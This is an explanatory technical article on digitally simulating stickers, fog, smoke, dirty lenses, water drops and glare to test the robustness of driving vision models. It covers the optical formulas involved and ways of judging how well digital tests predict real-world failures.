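# Digital approximations of real-world image degradation: stickers, dirty lenses, glare, fog and low light

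## From scene to classifier: where images degrade and what it means to predict a failure

Digital approximations of image degradation are software operations that make a clean photograph look as if it were taken in fog, in darkness or through a dirty lens, or as if a sticker hid part of a sign. Developers use them to estimate how well a machine vision system will perform in the real conditions. The alternative is a physical test, where the fog, dirt or darkness is present when the camera takes the picture. Most of the research concerns driving, where cameras have to read signs and detect pedestrians in all weather.

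The systems under test come in several types. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, such as "stop sign". A detector draws boxes around objects and labels each box. A segmentation model gives every pixel a label, such as road, car or sky. The usual score for a classifier is accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. The usual score for a detector is average precision, which combines the share of real objects it finds with the share of its boxes that are correct.

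Researchers usually score segmentation models by mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, such as road, they divide the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, they cover 120 together, so the score is 80/120, or 67 percent. Averaging these scores over classes gives traffic signs the same weight as road, whereas plain pixel accuracy would depend mostly on how well the model labels road and sky.

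### The imaging path

Light from a stop sign passes through the air, a windscreen or lens cover, and the lens before it reaches the sensor. A processor in the camera turns the sensor's readings into a finished image, which goes to the model. The simulation in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) follows the same order. It traces rays from a three-dimensional street scene through the surfaces of a lens, converts the light at the sensor into voltages and then digital values, makes an image from those values, and runs a car detector on the image.

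Each condition enters at its own place on this path.

| Stage | Condition | What happens to the light |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Stickers | The surface sends out a different pattern |
| Air | Fog, smoke | Some of the sign's light goes missing and scattered ambient light joins the rest |
| Windscreen or lens cover | Water, mud, grease | Deposits block, bend or blur it |
| Lens | Glare | Light from the sun or a lamp scatters across the image |
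| Sensor | Low light, overexposure | Too few photons arrive for a clean reading, or more than a pixel can record |
| In-camera processing | All of the above, in altered form | Tone curves, noise reduction and compression reshape the values |

Low light starts in the scene, but it degrades the image at the sensor, where random variation obscures the weak signal. The order of the stages matters because each one acts on the output of the one before. Fog reduces the contrast of a real sticker along with the sign beneath it, but a sticker digitally pasted into a photograph of a foggy road stays crisp.

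### Editing at the end of the path

*RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) lists the typical steps of in-camera processing: demosaicing (working out full colour for every pixel, since each pixel records only one colour), white balance, noise reduction, tone mapping and conversion to a standard colour space. Before these steps the image is "raw". Raw values are proportional to the light from the scene and typically have 12 bits of range, according to *Reversed Image Signal Processing and RAW Reconstruction. AIM 2022 Challenge Report* (2022). Processing ends that proportionality, and it also smooths or distorts fine detail in ways that depend on the scene and the device, according to *R³* (2025), a paper on removing rain from raw images.

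Cui and colleagues note that earlier robustness benchmarks mostly edit finished images, so they usually add digital approximations of fog or lens dirt after the camera has finished processing the image.

Adding a constant to every pixel of a finished image does not reproduce stray light, which brightens dark pixels more than bright ones once the tone curve is applied. Suppose stray light adds 0.10 to every pixel, on a scale where 1 is the most the sensor can record, and the tone curve raises each value to the power 1/2.2, a common choice. A dark pixel that goes from 0.01 to 0.11 at the sensor goes from 0.12 to 0.37 in the finished image, about a quarter of the full range. A bright pixel that goes from 0.50 to 0.60 at the sensor goes from 0.73 to 0.79, about a sixteenth of the range. *Rawgment* (Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues, 2022) makes the same criticism of changing contrast, brightness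 and hue after tone mapping, which produces images that no ambient light could have produced.

Adding noise to a finished image also gets the order wrong. The sensor adds noise early, and later processing spreads it between pixels. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) explains that demosaicing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so independent noise at each pixel is adequate for raw images but not for finished ones. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) notes that compression correlates the noise further. Order also matters for blur, because when a camera shakes, the light blurs before the electronics add noise. Yoshimura and colleagues observe that blurring a finished image smooths out this noise as well, so the result is too clean. Grease on a lens also blurs light before it reaches the sensor, so the same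 error presumably applies there.

Some information about a scene is lost before anyone edits the image file. A headlamp at the maximum value of an 8-bit image may have been slightly too bright for the camera or a thousand times too bright, and real glare depends on how bright it was. An ordinary photograph also doesn't record distances, which matter because fog hides far objects more than near ones. Cui and colleagues estimate distance with a separate model before adding fog, so any error in the estimate makes the fog less accurate.

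It is less clear how much all this affects a model's performance. Yoshimura and colleagues measured the effect, but for edits to training pictures rather than test pictures. They trained a person detector on 18,880 images, mostly in ordinary light, and tested it on 2,800 real images from extremely dark or high-contrast scenes, about half of them with strong camera shake. With a processor that applied only a simple tone curve, average precision was 20.4 percent when they edited the training pictures after the processor and 43.3 percent when they edited them before it. Correcting the noise as well raised it to 45.3 percent.

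That gap is probably larger than usual, because the tone curve was very steep (a power of 1/5) and the researchers had tuned the late edits for a different, more elaborate processor. With that processor, late edits reached 46.8 percent. Where the edit is made can therefore matter a great deal, but how much depends on the camera.

Developers can also edit the image at an earlier stage of processing. Cui and colleagues built a benchmark, RAW-Bench, that applies 17 corruptions, including low light, overexposure, flare, fog and sensor noise, to raw images. *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2019) simulates the whole process from street scene to network accuracy. Both methods are still approximate. A raw image has already passed through the lens before it is edited, and Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025)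 report in *SOLAS* that driving simulation lacks realistic models of lens aberrations.

### Why developers edit pictures anyway

The most obvious reason to simulate degradation digitally is that it is cheaper. Nobody has to wait for fog, close a road or risk a vehicle, and software can process thousands of pictures in parallel. Digital tests are also repeatable, because every model gets exactly the same degraded image, whereas real fog thickens and thins during a test.

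Reusable labels may be the most underrated advantage of digital edits. An edit leaves objects where they were, so the labels from the clean picture still apply. Real degraded images are laborious to label. Yoshimura and colleagues had to reprocess each of their dark and blurred test images by hand, often several times, before they could see the whole scene. A long exposure of the same scene can supply a clean reference, but with one camera this works only if nothing moves.

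Developers can also set the severity. Many corruptions come in five numbered levels, which makes it easy to plot how a score falls as conditions worsen, but the levels are not physical units. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) uses level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong for the models' task. This is a sensible way to get informative scores, though it does not tie level 3 to any measured density of fog.

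### Four meanings of "realistic"

A developer who calls a digital approximation realistic may mean that it looks right to a person, that a model gets the same score on it as in the real condition (level agreement), that several models come out in the same order (ranking agreement), or that a model fails on the same scenes (case agreement). An approximation can easily meet some of these standards but not others.

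How closely a synthetic image resembles a real one is a poor guide to whether a model will respond to both in the same way. Engineers say that "photo-realistic is not real". *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) explains that a close resemblance guarantees the same output only if the remaining pixel differences are too small to change it, and neural networks can change their outputs over differences that no person would notice. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) used 2,126 pairs of real street photographs and rendered copies. On the held-out test pairs, the rank correlation between how alike two pictures looked and how alike a driving model's outputs were lay between −0.10 and 0.21 for three models. The copies imitated the original lighting and weather, without added fog or dirt, so the result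 is evidence about the general principle more than about any particular corruption.

Agnihotri and colleagues found that digital snow looks unlike real snow, yet segmentation models' scores on the two had a correlation of 0.867. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, a 2019 paper on robot navigation, Kadian, Truong and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a simulator mainly by whether comparisons between models in simulation also hold in the real world.

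Suppose three models score 80, 70 and 60 percent on digital fog, and 50, 45 and 40 percent in real fog. The ranking is identical, but the digital test overstates the level of accuracy by 30, 25 and 20 points. Someone could use the digital test to pick the best model, but would be badly wrong to expect that model to read four in five signs in real fog, where it reads only half.

Correlation coefficients do not reveal the error. Spearman correlation, which compares only the order, equals 1 here. Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, also equals 1, because each real score is exactly half the digital score plus 10. Pearson correlation ignores any constant offset or rescaling, so *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a robotics paper, overstates what it measures by crediting it with capturing the calibration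 of scores. The straight line could be used to correct the level of the digital scores, but fitting it requires physical scores, and a fourth model may not fall on it.

Some ranking mistakes also matter more than others. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each model, it takes the largest real performance gap between that model and any other that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all the models. If digital fog swapped the two weaker models in the example above, the violation would be 5 points for each of them and 0 for the best, an average of 3.3. Kadian and colleagues counted reversals instead. Of the 36 pairs formed by nine navigation models, 9 changed order between simulation and a real room. A few changes to the simulator's settings cut this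 to 5.

A digital test can predict a model's accuracy exactly and still have poor case agreement. For example, a model tested on ten scenes might fail on scenes 1 to 3 in digital fog and on scenes 4 to 6 in real fog. Its accuracy is 70 percent in both tests, but the digital test predicted none of the three real failures and predicted three that did not occur.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, offer a measure for this, error consistency, which they devised to compare the mistakes of people and neural networks. It starts from the share of cases where two sets of results match, with both right or both wrong. Here that is scenes 7 to 10, or 0.40. Two unrelated tests at 70 percent would match on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of scenes by chance. Error consistency is the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

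κ = (0.40 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ −0.43

A value of 1 means identical failures, and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Ten scenes are far too few to conclude much from −0.43, because if each test drew its three failures at random, the two sets would have no scene in common 29 percent of the time.

A large error in level rules out close case agreement, but a correct level does not guarantee it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that error consistency cannot be high when the two accuracies differ substantially. In the fog example, the best model's accuracies are 80 and 50 percent, so its results must differ on at least 30 percent of scenes, and its κ cannot exceed 0.4.

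Measuring case agreement requires matched pictures of the same scene, which are hard to get. Agnihotri and colleagues compared edited images from one set of streets with real bad-weather images from similar places, which can test ranking agreement but not case agreement. Cheng and colleagues paired 90 real street photographs with synthetic versions of each. In one photograph, a detector missed two of six nearby cars. In the synthetic version, it found both but missed a different one.

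### Matching the claim to the purpose

Choosing a model requires only ranking agreement, which means the digital test must put the candidate models in the right order, even if its error rates are wrong. The error rates themselves must be right, however, if the test is used to estimate risk. In the fog example, the best model misses 20 percent of signs in the digital test but 50 percent in reality, so a risk estimate based on the test would be too low by a factor of 2.5. A score used to estimate risk should also count the errors that matter. Cheng and colleagues leave out very distant objects, reasoning that a car at low speed has no immediate need to detect a pedestrian 200 metres away.

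Finding faults requires case agreement, but repairing them may also require the model to produce its output for the same reason in both pictures. Safaei and colleagues describe a model that steers left in both the real and the synthetic picture, in one because of a pedestrian and in the other because of a road sign. The outputs match, but an engineer who studied the synthetic picture would draw the wrong conclusion about why the model steers left in the real one.

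Still, a digital test with mediocre case agreement can be worth running to find possible faults, because engineers can check each one physically and lose only time if it isn't real. Missed faults are more serious, since nobody goes looking for them. A digital test that finds no faults is evidence of safety only if it rarely misses them, and engineers need physical tests on the same scenes to find out whether that is true.

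## Optical models of stickers, fog and smoke

A sticker is the easiest of these conditions to imitate digitally because it changes only one patch of a surface. Fog changes every pixel, by an amount that depends on how far away the object shown at that pixel is.

### Pasting a sticker onto a sign

The basic operation, compositing, mixes two pictures pixel by pixel:

I′ = (1 − m)·I + m·S

Here I is the original photograph, S is the sticker image and I′ is the result. The mask m is 1 where the sticker covers a pixel and 0 where it doesn't. Along the sticker's edge, m is between 0 and 1 because an edge pixel receives light from both the sticker and the surface behind it.

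Like stray light, a sticker has to be added before the tone curve, or its edge pixels will have the wrong brightness. Suppose a pixel lies half on a black sticker and half on a white surface of brightness 1. It receives half the light of a fully white pixel, which the tone curve used earlier (a power of 1/2.2) turns into 0.73. Adding the sticker to the finished image instead gives 0.50, which is much too dark. In a close-up, the error affects only a thin outline, but on a distant sign, where a sticker may be three pixels wide, it affects most of the sticker.

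The picture S also has to look as if the camera had photographed it on the sign. Signs rarely face the camera squarely, so the sticker needs a perspective warp, which maps a flat shape to its appearance from an angle. Four matching points determine the warp. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for optimised stickers, which are designed to make a model fail, built from 14,651 photographed signs. It takes the four points from each sign's outline, using the corners of polygons and the ends of the long and short axes of round signs, which look like ellipses from an angle. A triangle has only three corners, so triangular signs get a simpler warp that keeps parallel lines parallel.

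The sticker must also match the lighting on the sign. Hingun and colleagues multiply the sticker's values by a contrast factor and add an offset. The offset is the 20th percentile of the sign's own pixel values, and the factor is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If the two percentiles are 0.15 and 0.55 on a sign in shade, black print becomes 0.15 and white becomes 0.55.

*Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022) uses a different method for ordinary stickers of the kind vandals apply. It multiplies the sticker's pixel values by the image's average brightness, then by the ratio of the image's standard deviation to the sticker's, so pure black stays at 0. In haze or stray light, even the darkest part of a real sign looks grey, so adding an offset should work better there. The method also blurs the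 sticker horizontally to imitate the car's movement, with a longer blur for less sharp images. Imitating an out-of-focus lens would require a blur in every direction.

To test how closely digital stickers match photographed ones, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed sticker, then pasted a digital sticker onto each bare sign and compared the two. The perspective warp cut the error in the corners' positions by about a third relative to shifting and resizing alone. Relighting left a typical error of 0.11 in the sticker's pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. This slightly understates the error on new images, because the researchers chose the relighting percentile on the same 44 pairs. Without relighting, optimised stickers lowered the average precision of two detectors by 15 and 17 points more than relit ones did, so pasting stickers at full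 brightness overstates the danger they pose.

The last step is to limit the sticker to colours that a printer can produce, because screens can show saturated greens and blues that ordinary inks cannot. Researchers can print a colour chart, photograph it, and use only the colours in the photograph. The chart is valid only for the printer and paper used to make it. Limiting the colours matters most for optimised stickers, whose effect may depend on exact colours.

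### What a pasted sticker lacks

A single contrast factor and offset for the whole sign cannot reproduce gloss or a shadow across half of the sign. A shiny sticker reflects the sky or the sun, and the bright patch moves across it as the car approaches. Old stickers also curl at the edges, which changes their outline and casts small shadows on the sign.

The largest omission in digital sticker models is probably retroreflection, which matters at night. Road signs have retroreflective sheeting, which sends headlight beams back towards the car, while an ordinary paper or vinyl sticker scatters the light in all directions. A white sticker that blends into the white of a sign by day can therefore look nearly black against it under headlights. An edit that copies the sticker's daytime brightness gets this contrast badly wrong, even if its geometry is accurate.

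A large white sticker on a nearby sign can also change the camera's automatic exposure and white balance for the whole picture, and sharpening and compression alter the sticker's edges. A small sticker on a distant sign presumably has a negligible effect on exposure, but the changes to its edges are not negligible. The physical experiments with stickers, described later, include all of these effects.

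### Koschmieder's law

Fog consists of water droplets, which scatter light. Consider the light travelling from a sign to a camera, and let L be its brightness. In a thin slice of fog of thickness ds, droplets scatter a fraction β·ds of this light out of the path. They also scatter ambient daylight into the path. This added light is the airlight, and it contributes β·A·ds, where A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The net change is

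dL/ds = β(A − L)

Each slice closes the same fraction of the gap between L and A, so the gap shrinks exponentially. If the sign has brightness J in clear air and stands at distance d, the camera receives

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

The transmission t is the share of the sign's light that gets through. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016), a survey of methods for removing haze from pictures, derives the same two terms by dividing the air into thin slices. *DehazeNeRF* (2023) derives them from the general theory of how light travels through a scattering medium. Its derivation assumes that the fog emits no light and absorbs very little, that light scatters only once, and that the fog and the ambient light are the same everywhere and in every direction.

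The formula goes back to Koschmieder (1924), in *Theorie der horizontalen Sichtweite*, a two-part paper on how far people can see horizontally. He studied contrast, which is the difference in brightness between an object and the horizon as a fraction of the horizon's brightness. If the horizon has brightness A, the formula makes contrast proportional to t, a relationship meteorologists call Koschmieder's law. Narasimhan and Nayar (2002), in *Vision and the Atmosphere*, recovered clear-day colours and three-dimensional structure from two or more pictures taken in different weather. Adding fog is easier than removing it, and researchers still use the same formula to do so, for example in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026).

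The coefficient β sets the density of the fog, but people usually describe fog by its visibility. The World Meteorological Organization's guide *Measurement of Visibility* defines the meteorological optical range V as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5 percent of its original strength. Setting e^(−βV) = 0.05 gives β = 2.996/V, or about 3.0/V. Fog by definition has a visibility below 1 kilometre, so β is at least 0.003 per metre.

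Koschmieder proposed that people stop seeing an object when its contrast falls to 2 percent rather than 5, which gives β = 3.912/V. *UniSER* (2025), a system for removing haze and similar effects from images, follows that convention, so its "50-metre" fog would have a visibility of 38 metres on the 5 percent definition. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) applies the 5 percent rule to a visibility of 100 metres but gets a β of 0.0375 instead of the correct 0.030. A β of 0.0375 corresponds to a visibility of 80 metres. β is therefore a more reliable basis for comparing fog tests than the stated visibility.

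### A sign in 50-metre fog

This example assumes a visibility of 50 metres, an airlight A of 0.7, and a sign with white parts of brightness 0.8 and red parts of brightness 0.2. These values are proportional to light. The last column shows a flat overlay, which mixes every pixel with the same grey in the same proportion. The overlay is set to match real fog at 20 metres.

| Distance | Transmission t | White | Red | Difference | Difference with flat overlay |
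|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 | – |
| 10 m | 0.55 | 0.755 | 0.425 | 0.330 | 0.181 |
| 20 m | 0.30 | 0.730 | 0.549 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 50 m | 0.05 | 0.705 | 0.675 | 0.030 | 0.181 |

Fog darkens the white a little and brightens the red a lot, because both move towards 0.7. By 50 metres they are almost the same.

No flat overlay can reproduce the way fog reduces contrast with distance. If the picture contains one sign at 20 metres and another at 50, fog leaves the nearer sign with six times the contrast of the farther one, while the overlay leaves them equal. The overlay in the table makes the farther sign much too easy to read, and one dense enough to give that sign the right contrast would nearly erase the nearer one. Narasimhan and Nayar (2003), in *Interactive (De)Weathering of an Image using Physical Models*, make the general point that bad weather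 degrades an image exponentially with depth. A score on a flat overlay is therefore a poor guide to the distance at which a car can first read a sign in fog, which is often what a developer wants to know.

Applying the formula to a finished image causes a smaller error. With the same tone curve as before, the difference at 20 metres should be 0.105 in the finished image, but applying the formula to the finished values gives 0.127, about a fifth too high.

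### Where the distances come from

A stereo camera can supply the distances missing from an ordinary photograph by estimating them from how far an object shifts between the left and right pictures. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) used stereo distances to add fog to street scenes and found that the raw distances had large holes and severe errors.

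The repair first discards distances where the matched pixels in the two pictures differ too much in colour. It then divides the image into about 2,000 small regions and fits a flat plane to the distances in each region that has enough good ones. A region without enough is given the plane of a nearby, reliable region of similar colour. The method also converts depth, measured straight ahead, into distance along the line of sight, which is 15 percent longer for an object 30 degrees off to the side. Finally, it smooths the transmission map while keeping its edges aligned with those in the photograph.

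Lidar, which times laser pulses, measures distance more directly, but it returns scattered points, so software has to fill the gaps. The cheapest source of depth is a network that estimates it from a single picture. *Restoring Without Forgetting* (Ashrafee and Krawczyk, 2026) uses one called MiDaS to add haze to ordinary photographs. MiDaS gives relative depth, with no scale in metres. Since t depends only on β times d, doubling all the distances has the same effect as halving the visibility. Fog made from relative depth can therefore look convincing without corresponding to any particular visibility.

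Errors in distance matter more in dense fog. If the estimate is 5 metres too long, the object's contrast is 26 percent too low when visibility is 50 metres, but only 3 percent too low when it is 500 metres. Errors are more conspicuous at the outlines of objects. If the software assigns the rim of a sign 20 metres away the distance of a building 100 metres away, the rim disappears while the middle stays visible. A gap in the distance data that the software reads as zero distance becomes a patch without fog. A model could respond to these artefacts, which real fog does not produce.

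*Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts* assigns distances by height in the picture instead of using measured ones. The distance increases steadily from 0 metres at the bottom to 160 metres at the top. This is tolerable for an empty road, but if a lorry 10 metres ahead reaches halfway up the picture, the method fogs its top as if it were 80 metres away, with a transmission of 0.05 instead of 0.69.

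### Light that scatters more than once

Fog droplets scatter light mostly at small angles to its original direction, so some of the scattered light from the sign still reaches the camera after one or more deflections. It arrives from a slightly different direction and forms a blurred image of the sign over the sharp, dimmed one. Koschmieder's formula omits this blur because it treats scattered light from the sign as lost.

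The effect is most obvious as a glow around lamps. Narasimhan and Nayar (2003), in *Shedding Light on the Weather*, calculated the shape of this glow for light that scatters many times. In moderately dense conditions, fog gives a narrower glow than haze because its larger droplets scatter light more strongly forward. In very dense conditions, the glows are wide and look much alike. Software can draw the glow by blurring the lamp's image with the calculated shape, which is far quicker than tracing millions of light rays. The calculated glow closely matched a photograph of a lamp about a kilometre away, although that test took place in rain.

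According to Narasimhan and Nayar, multiple scattering is very small when the scattering coefficient β times the distance d is below about 1. In fog with 50-metre visibility, this holds only within about 17 metres, and the signs a car most needs to read early are farther away.

The consequences for objects without lamps are less familiar. Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, argue that Koschmieder's law is right for fine details and edges but too pessimistic for large objects at close range in dense fog. Forward scattering swaps light between neighbouring points. That destroys the contrast between two thin strokes of a letter, but it matters less in the middle of a large dark shape, where the light that strays in comes from the same shape. For large objects they replace β with a smaller coefficient:

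k = β − ε·b

Here b is the part of β due to forward scattering, and ε runs from 0 for a tiny target to 1 for a very broad one. If we assume, for illustration, that 90 percent of scattering is forward and ε is 0.5, an object 20 metres away in 50-metre fog would keep 52 percent of its contrast instead of 30 percent.

Lee and Shang's argument is theoretical, illustrated with photographs of buildings in a dust storm, where the windows disappear before the buildings do. Their argument suggests that digital fog fades the outline of a nearby lorry too much relative to the lettering on its side. A detector that relies on large shapes might therefore do better in real fog than the digital test predicts. The formulas in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* and in Ashrafee and Krawczyk's paper, both from 2026, still have no term for the blurred light.

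### Headlights and low sun

The formula uses one value of A for the whole picture. Sakaridis and colleagues note that this generally holds only in daytime. Even then it can fail when the sun is low, because forward scattering makes the fog brighter in the sun's direction.

At night the headlights supply much of the airlight. Light from a lamp spreads out as it travels, and fog weakens it on the way out and again on the way back. For a lamp right beside the camera, the backscatter from each metre of fog at distance s is proportional to e^(−2βs)/s². In 50-metre fog, the metre of fog 5 metres away sends back almost 100 times as much light as the metre 20 metres away. Real headlamps sit below the camera, so their beams enter its view some way ahead, but they still create a bright veil close to the car. A constant A cannot reproduce this veil because its shape depends on where the lamps are and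 where they point.

The first term of the formula fails at night too. Light from the car's headlights crosses the fog twice, on the way to a sign and back, so a sign lit only by them at 20 metres keeps t², or 9 percent, of its clear-night brightness, rather than 30 percent. A traffic light's own light crosses the fog only once. A simulated night image must therefore treat signs and lamps differently and add a glow around each lamp. *A Practical Analytic Single Scattering Model for Real Time Rendering* (Sun, Ramamoorthi and colleagues, 2005) points out that the simple fog in most real-time graphics leaves out these glows. Its formula for light that scatters once between a lamp and the viewer is fast enough for interactive use but requires the position of every lamp.

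*Into the Fog* (2024), a test of software that tracks people and objects in video, applies the daytime formula to a brightly lit square at night and to an indoor crowd. This makes tracking harder, but there is no evidence that the difficulty matches that of real fog in those places.

### Patchy fog

When density varies, βd in the formula becomes the sum of β along the line of sight. If half of a 20-metre path is clear and the other half has 50-metre fog, t is 0.55, compared with 0.30 when the fog fills the whole path. *UniSER* lets the density fall exponentially with height to imitate how haze thins above the ground. Drifting banks of fog need a full three-dimensional density map, and in video the banks have to stay in place as the car moves through them.

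Sakaridis and colleagues acknowledge that uniform fog is a strong assumption, but think the resulting images can be good stand-ins for real ones if the transmission map is accurate. That is plausible for average scores but harder to believe for individual scenes, where a real bank of fog may hide one sign and leave its neighbour clear. Measuring the real fog doesn't fully solve the problem, because fixed visibility meters sample one place. WMO notes that their use depends on assuming the fog has the same density along the whole path.

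### Smoke

Smoke scatters light, as fog does, but dark smoke also contains soot, which absorbs it. Both processes remove light from the path, while only scattering adds any. If ω is the share of the lost light that the particles scatter rather than absorb, the formula becomes

I = J·t + ω·A(1 − t)

For fog, ω is close to 1. In smoke with an ω of 0.5 and enough density to give the same transmission of 0.30 at 20 metres, the white of the sign falls to 0.49 and the red to 0.30. The difference is still 0.18, but the white is now 1.6 times as bright as the red, compared with 1.3 times in fog. Dark smoke washes out an image less than fog of equal transmission, but darkens it more. Thick smoke would darken it further, because it also absorbs daylight before that light reaches the line of sight. The camera may compensate with a longer exposure, which adds blur, or more amplification, which makes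 noise more visible.

Fog droplets are large enough to scatter all visible colours about equally, so a fog model can use the same β for every colour channel. Fine smoke particles scatter blue light more than red, which is why thin smoke looks bluish against a dark background and turns a light behind it orange. *UniSER* therefore allows a separate coefficient for each colour channel and generates smoke in several colours and shapes. *Into the Fog* uses the same formula for fog and smoke, with no absorption term. This is reasonable for pale smoke but would make the black smoke from a burning vehicle far too bright.

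## Optical models of dirty lenses, glare, low light and overexposure

Like fog, dirt on a lens blocks part of the light from the scene and scatters light from elsewhere into the camera. But it affects a near sign and a far one equally if they appear in the same part of the picture, so a digital version doesn't need a distance map.

### Dirt and grease

The usual formula is

I′ = a·I + b

where I is the picture through clean glass, a is the share of its light that the dirt lets through, and b is the light that the dirt scatters in. Both a and b vary across the picture, and all values must be proportional to light. Clean glass has an a of 1 and a b of 0.

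Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, write b as the product of a fixed map of how strongly each part of the dirt scatters light and c, the total light falling on the lens, which changes with the scene. To test this, they projected shifted checkerboards onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. Black squares give out almost no light, so the light recorded there came from the dirt. A checkerboard lights half the scene, so the dirt should scatter half as much light as it does under plain white. The picture they predicted for plain white differed from the real one by 0.6 percent on average.

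Because the factor c varies between pictures, the same dirt can be barely visible in one and severe in the next. For two photographs taken through one dirty lens, Gu and colleagues estimated c at about 1.4 and 5.5. Suppose the dirt lets through 80 percent of the light, and a sign has white parts at 0.40 and red parts at 0.10, so the white is 4 times as bright as the red. If b is 0.02, the white is still 3.4 times as bright. If b is four times as high, at 0.08, the ratio falls to 2.5. A digital test that applies the same dirt to every picture at the same strength misses this variation. The right strength can't be worked out from the picture alone either, because the lens also catches light from outside the frame.

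The formula assumes that light reaches the dirt fairly evenly from all directions. Fingerprints, dust and droplets mostly scatter light forward, so dirt in front of a bright sky glows more than dirt in front of a hedge. Gu and colleagues correct for this by adding a term proportional to the brightness of the scene behind the dirt, and they set the term's weight by trial and error. Their method still fails when the sun shines straight into the lens. Thick grease also bends light through small angles, which blurs the scene behind it, and the formula doesn't include this blur.

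### Why dirt on a lens looks soft

A camera focused on the road collects light from each point of the scene across the whole width of its aperture, the opening that admits light. Willson, Maimone and colleagues (2005) applied this to dust on Mars rover cameras in *An Optical Model for Image Artifacts Produced by Dust Particles on Lenses*. The light headed for one pixel forms a cone, which is about as wide as the aperture where it crosses the dusty glass. A speck smaller than the cone blocks a share of the light equal to the speck's area divided by the cone's area there, so a speck 1 mm wide in front of a 3 mm aperture blocks at most (1/3)², or 11 percent, of the light at any pixel.

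The cones of neighbouring pixels overlap on the glass, so one speck slightly dims a large group of pixels. For example, in a camera with a focal length of 6 mm, pixels 3 micrometres wide and a protective cover 20 mm in front of the lens, a pinhole aperture would make the speck appear as a black disc 100 pixels wide. With the 3 mm aperture, the speck causes 11 percent dimming across a disc 200 pixels wide, and the dimming fades to nothing at a width of 400 pixels. A sharp black patch is therefore an inaccurate model, because it could completely hide a distant sign, while the real speck would hardly change how the sign looks.

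Willson and colleagues tested the model's predicted mark sizes by scattering particles of about 0.25, 0.5 and 1 mm on a window in front of a lens. At the narrowest aperture, the model predicted marks 98 pixels wide, and the real marks measured 90 to 102. At the widest, it predicted 195 pixels, and the real marks measured 191 to 203. As expected, particles of different sizes left marks of about the same size at a given aperture, and larger particles only made the marks darker. The particles varied too much for the researchers to check the predicted darkness exactly.

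A deposit much wider than the aperture blocks all the light at its centre. A splash of mud 10 mm wide on the same cover leaves a black area corresponding to its central 7 mm, with a soft edge 300 pixels wide. Moving the 1 mm speck to a windscreen 100 mm in front of the lens shrinks the whole mark to 80 pixels wide, but the speck still dims those pixels by 11 percent. A small speck blocks a larger share of the light when the aperture is narrow. In simulations for a Mars lander's descent camera, Willson and colleagues found that a grain 0.25 mm wide removed 16 percent of the light, which implies an aperture about 0.6 mm wide.

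In video, simulated dirt has to stay at the same pixels while the scene moves behind it. *Let's See Clearly* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this motion to repair footage from a dirty lens, since neighbouring frames can show what the dirt hides in the current one. A test that draws new dirt for each frame makes tracking too easy, because a sign hidden in one frame will probably be visible in the next.

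### Water drops

A water drop needs its own operation because it redirects light as well as dimming it. A drop on flat glass acts as a small lens. If its surface has a radius of curvature of 2 mm, its focal length is about 6 mm, and it forms a tiny, upside-down, wide-angle image of the road just behind the glass. The camera is focused much farther away, so it records this image as a soft blob, often bright at the bottom, where the drop shows the sky, and dark at the top, where it shows the road.

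The dirt formula cannot reproduce this with a fixed a and b, because the brightness inside the drop depends on other parts of the scene. A more faithful simulation traces rays from each pixel through the drop's curved surface to find which parts of the scene the pixel receives light from. Averaging rays across the whole aperture produces the blur. An ordinary photograph often doesn't show everything this method needs, because a strongly curved drop bends in light from outside the frame. A faster method pastes a shrunken, inverted and blurred copy of the photograph into each drop, which gives roughly the right brightness but not the right content.

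The aperture also limits a drop's effect. A drop 1 mm wide in front of a 3 mm aperture alters at most 11 percent of the light at any pixel, the same limit as for a speck of that size. Large drops and continuous films of water can redirect all of the light. A film of uneven thickness distorts the scene differently at every point, and the distortion changes from frame to frame as the water runs.

### Veiling glare, flare and ghosts

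Even in a clean camera, light from the sun or a headlamp can reach parts of the sensor where it doesn't belong. Talvala, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging*, distinguish veiling glare, a smooth wash of light over the picture, from lens flare, which has visible shapes. Veiling glare comes from light that scatters in the glass or reflects off the lens surfaces, the inside of the lens barrel and the sensor. The light source can be outside the frame.

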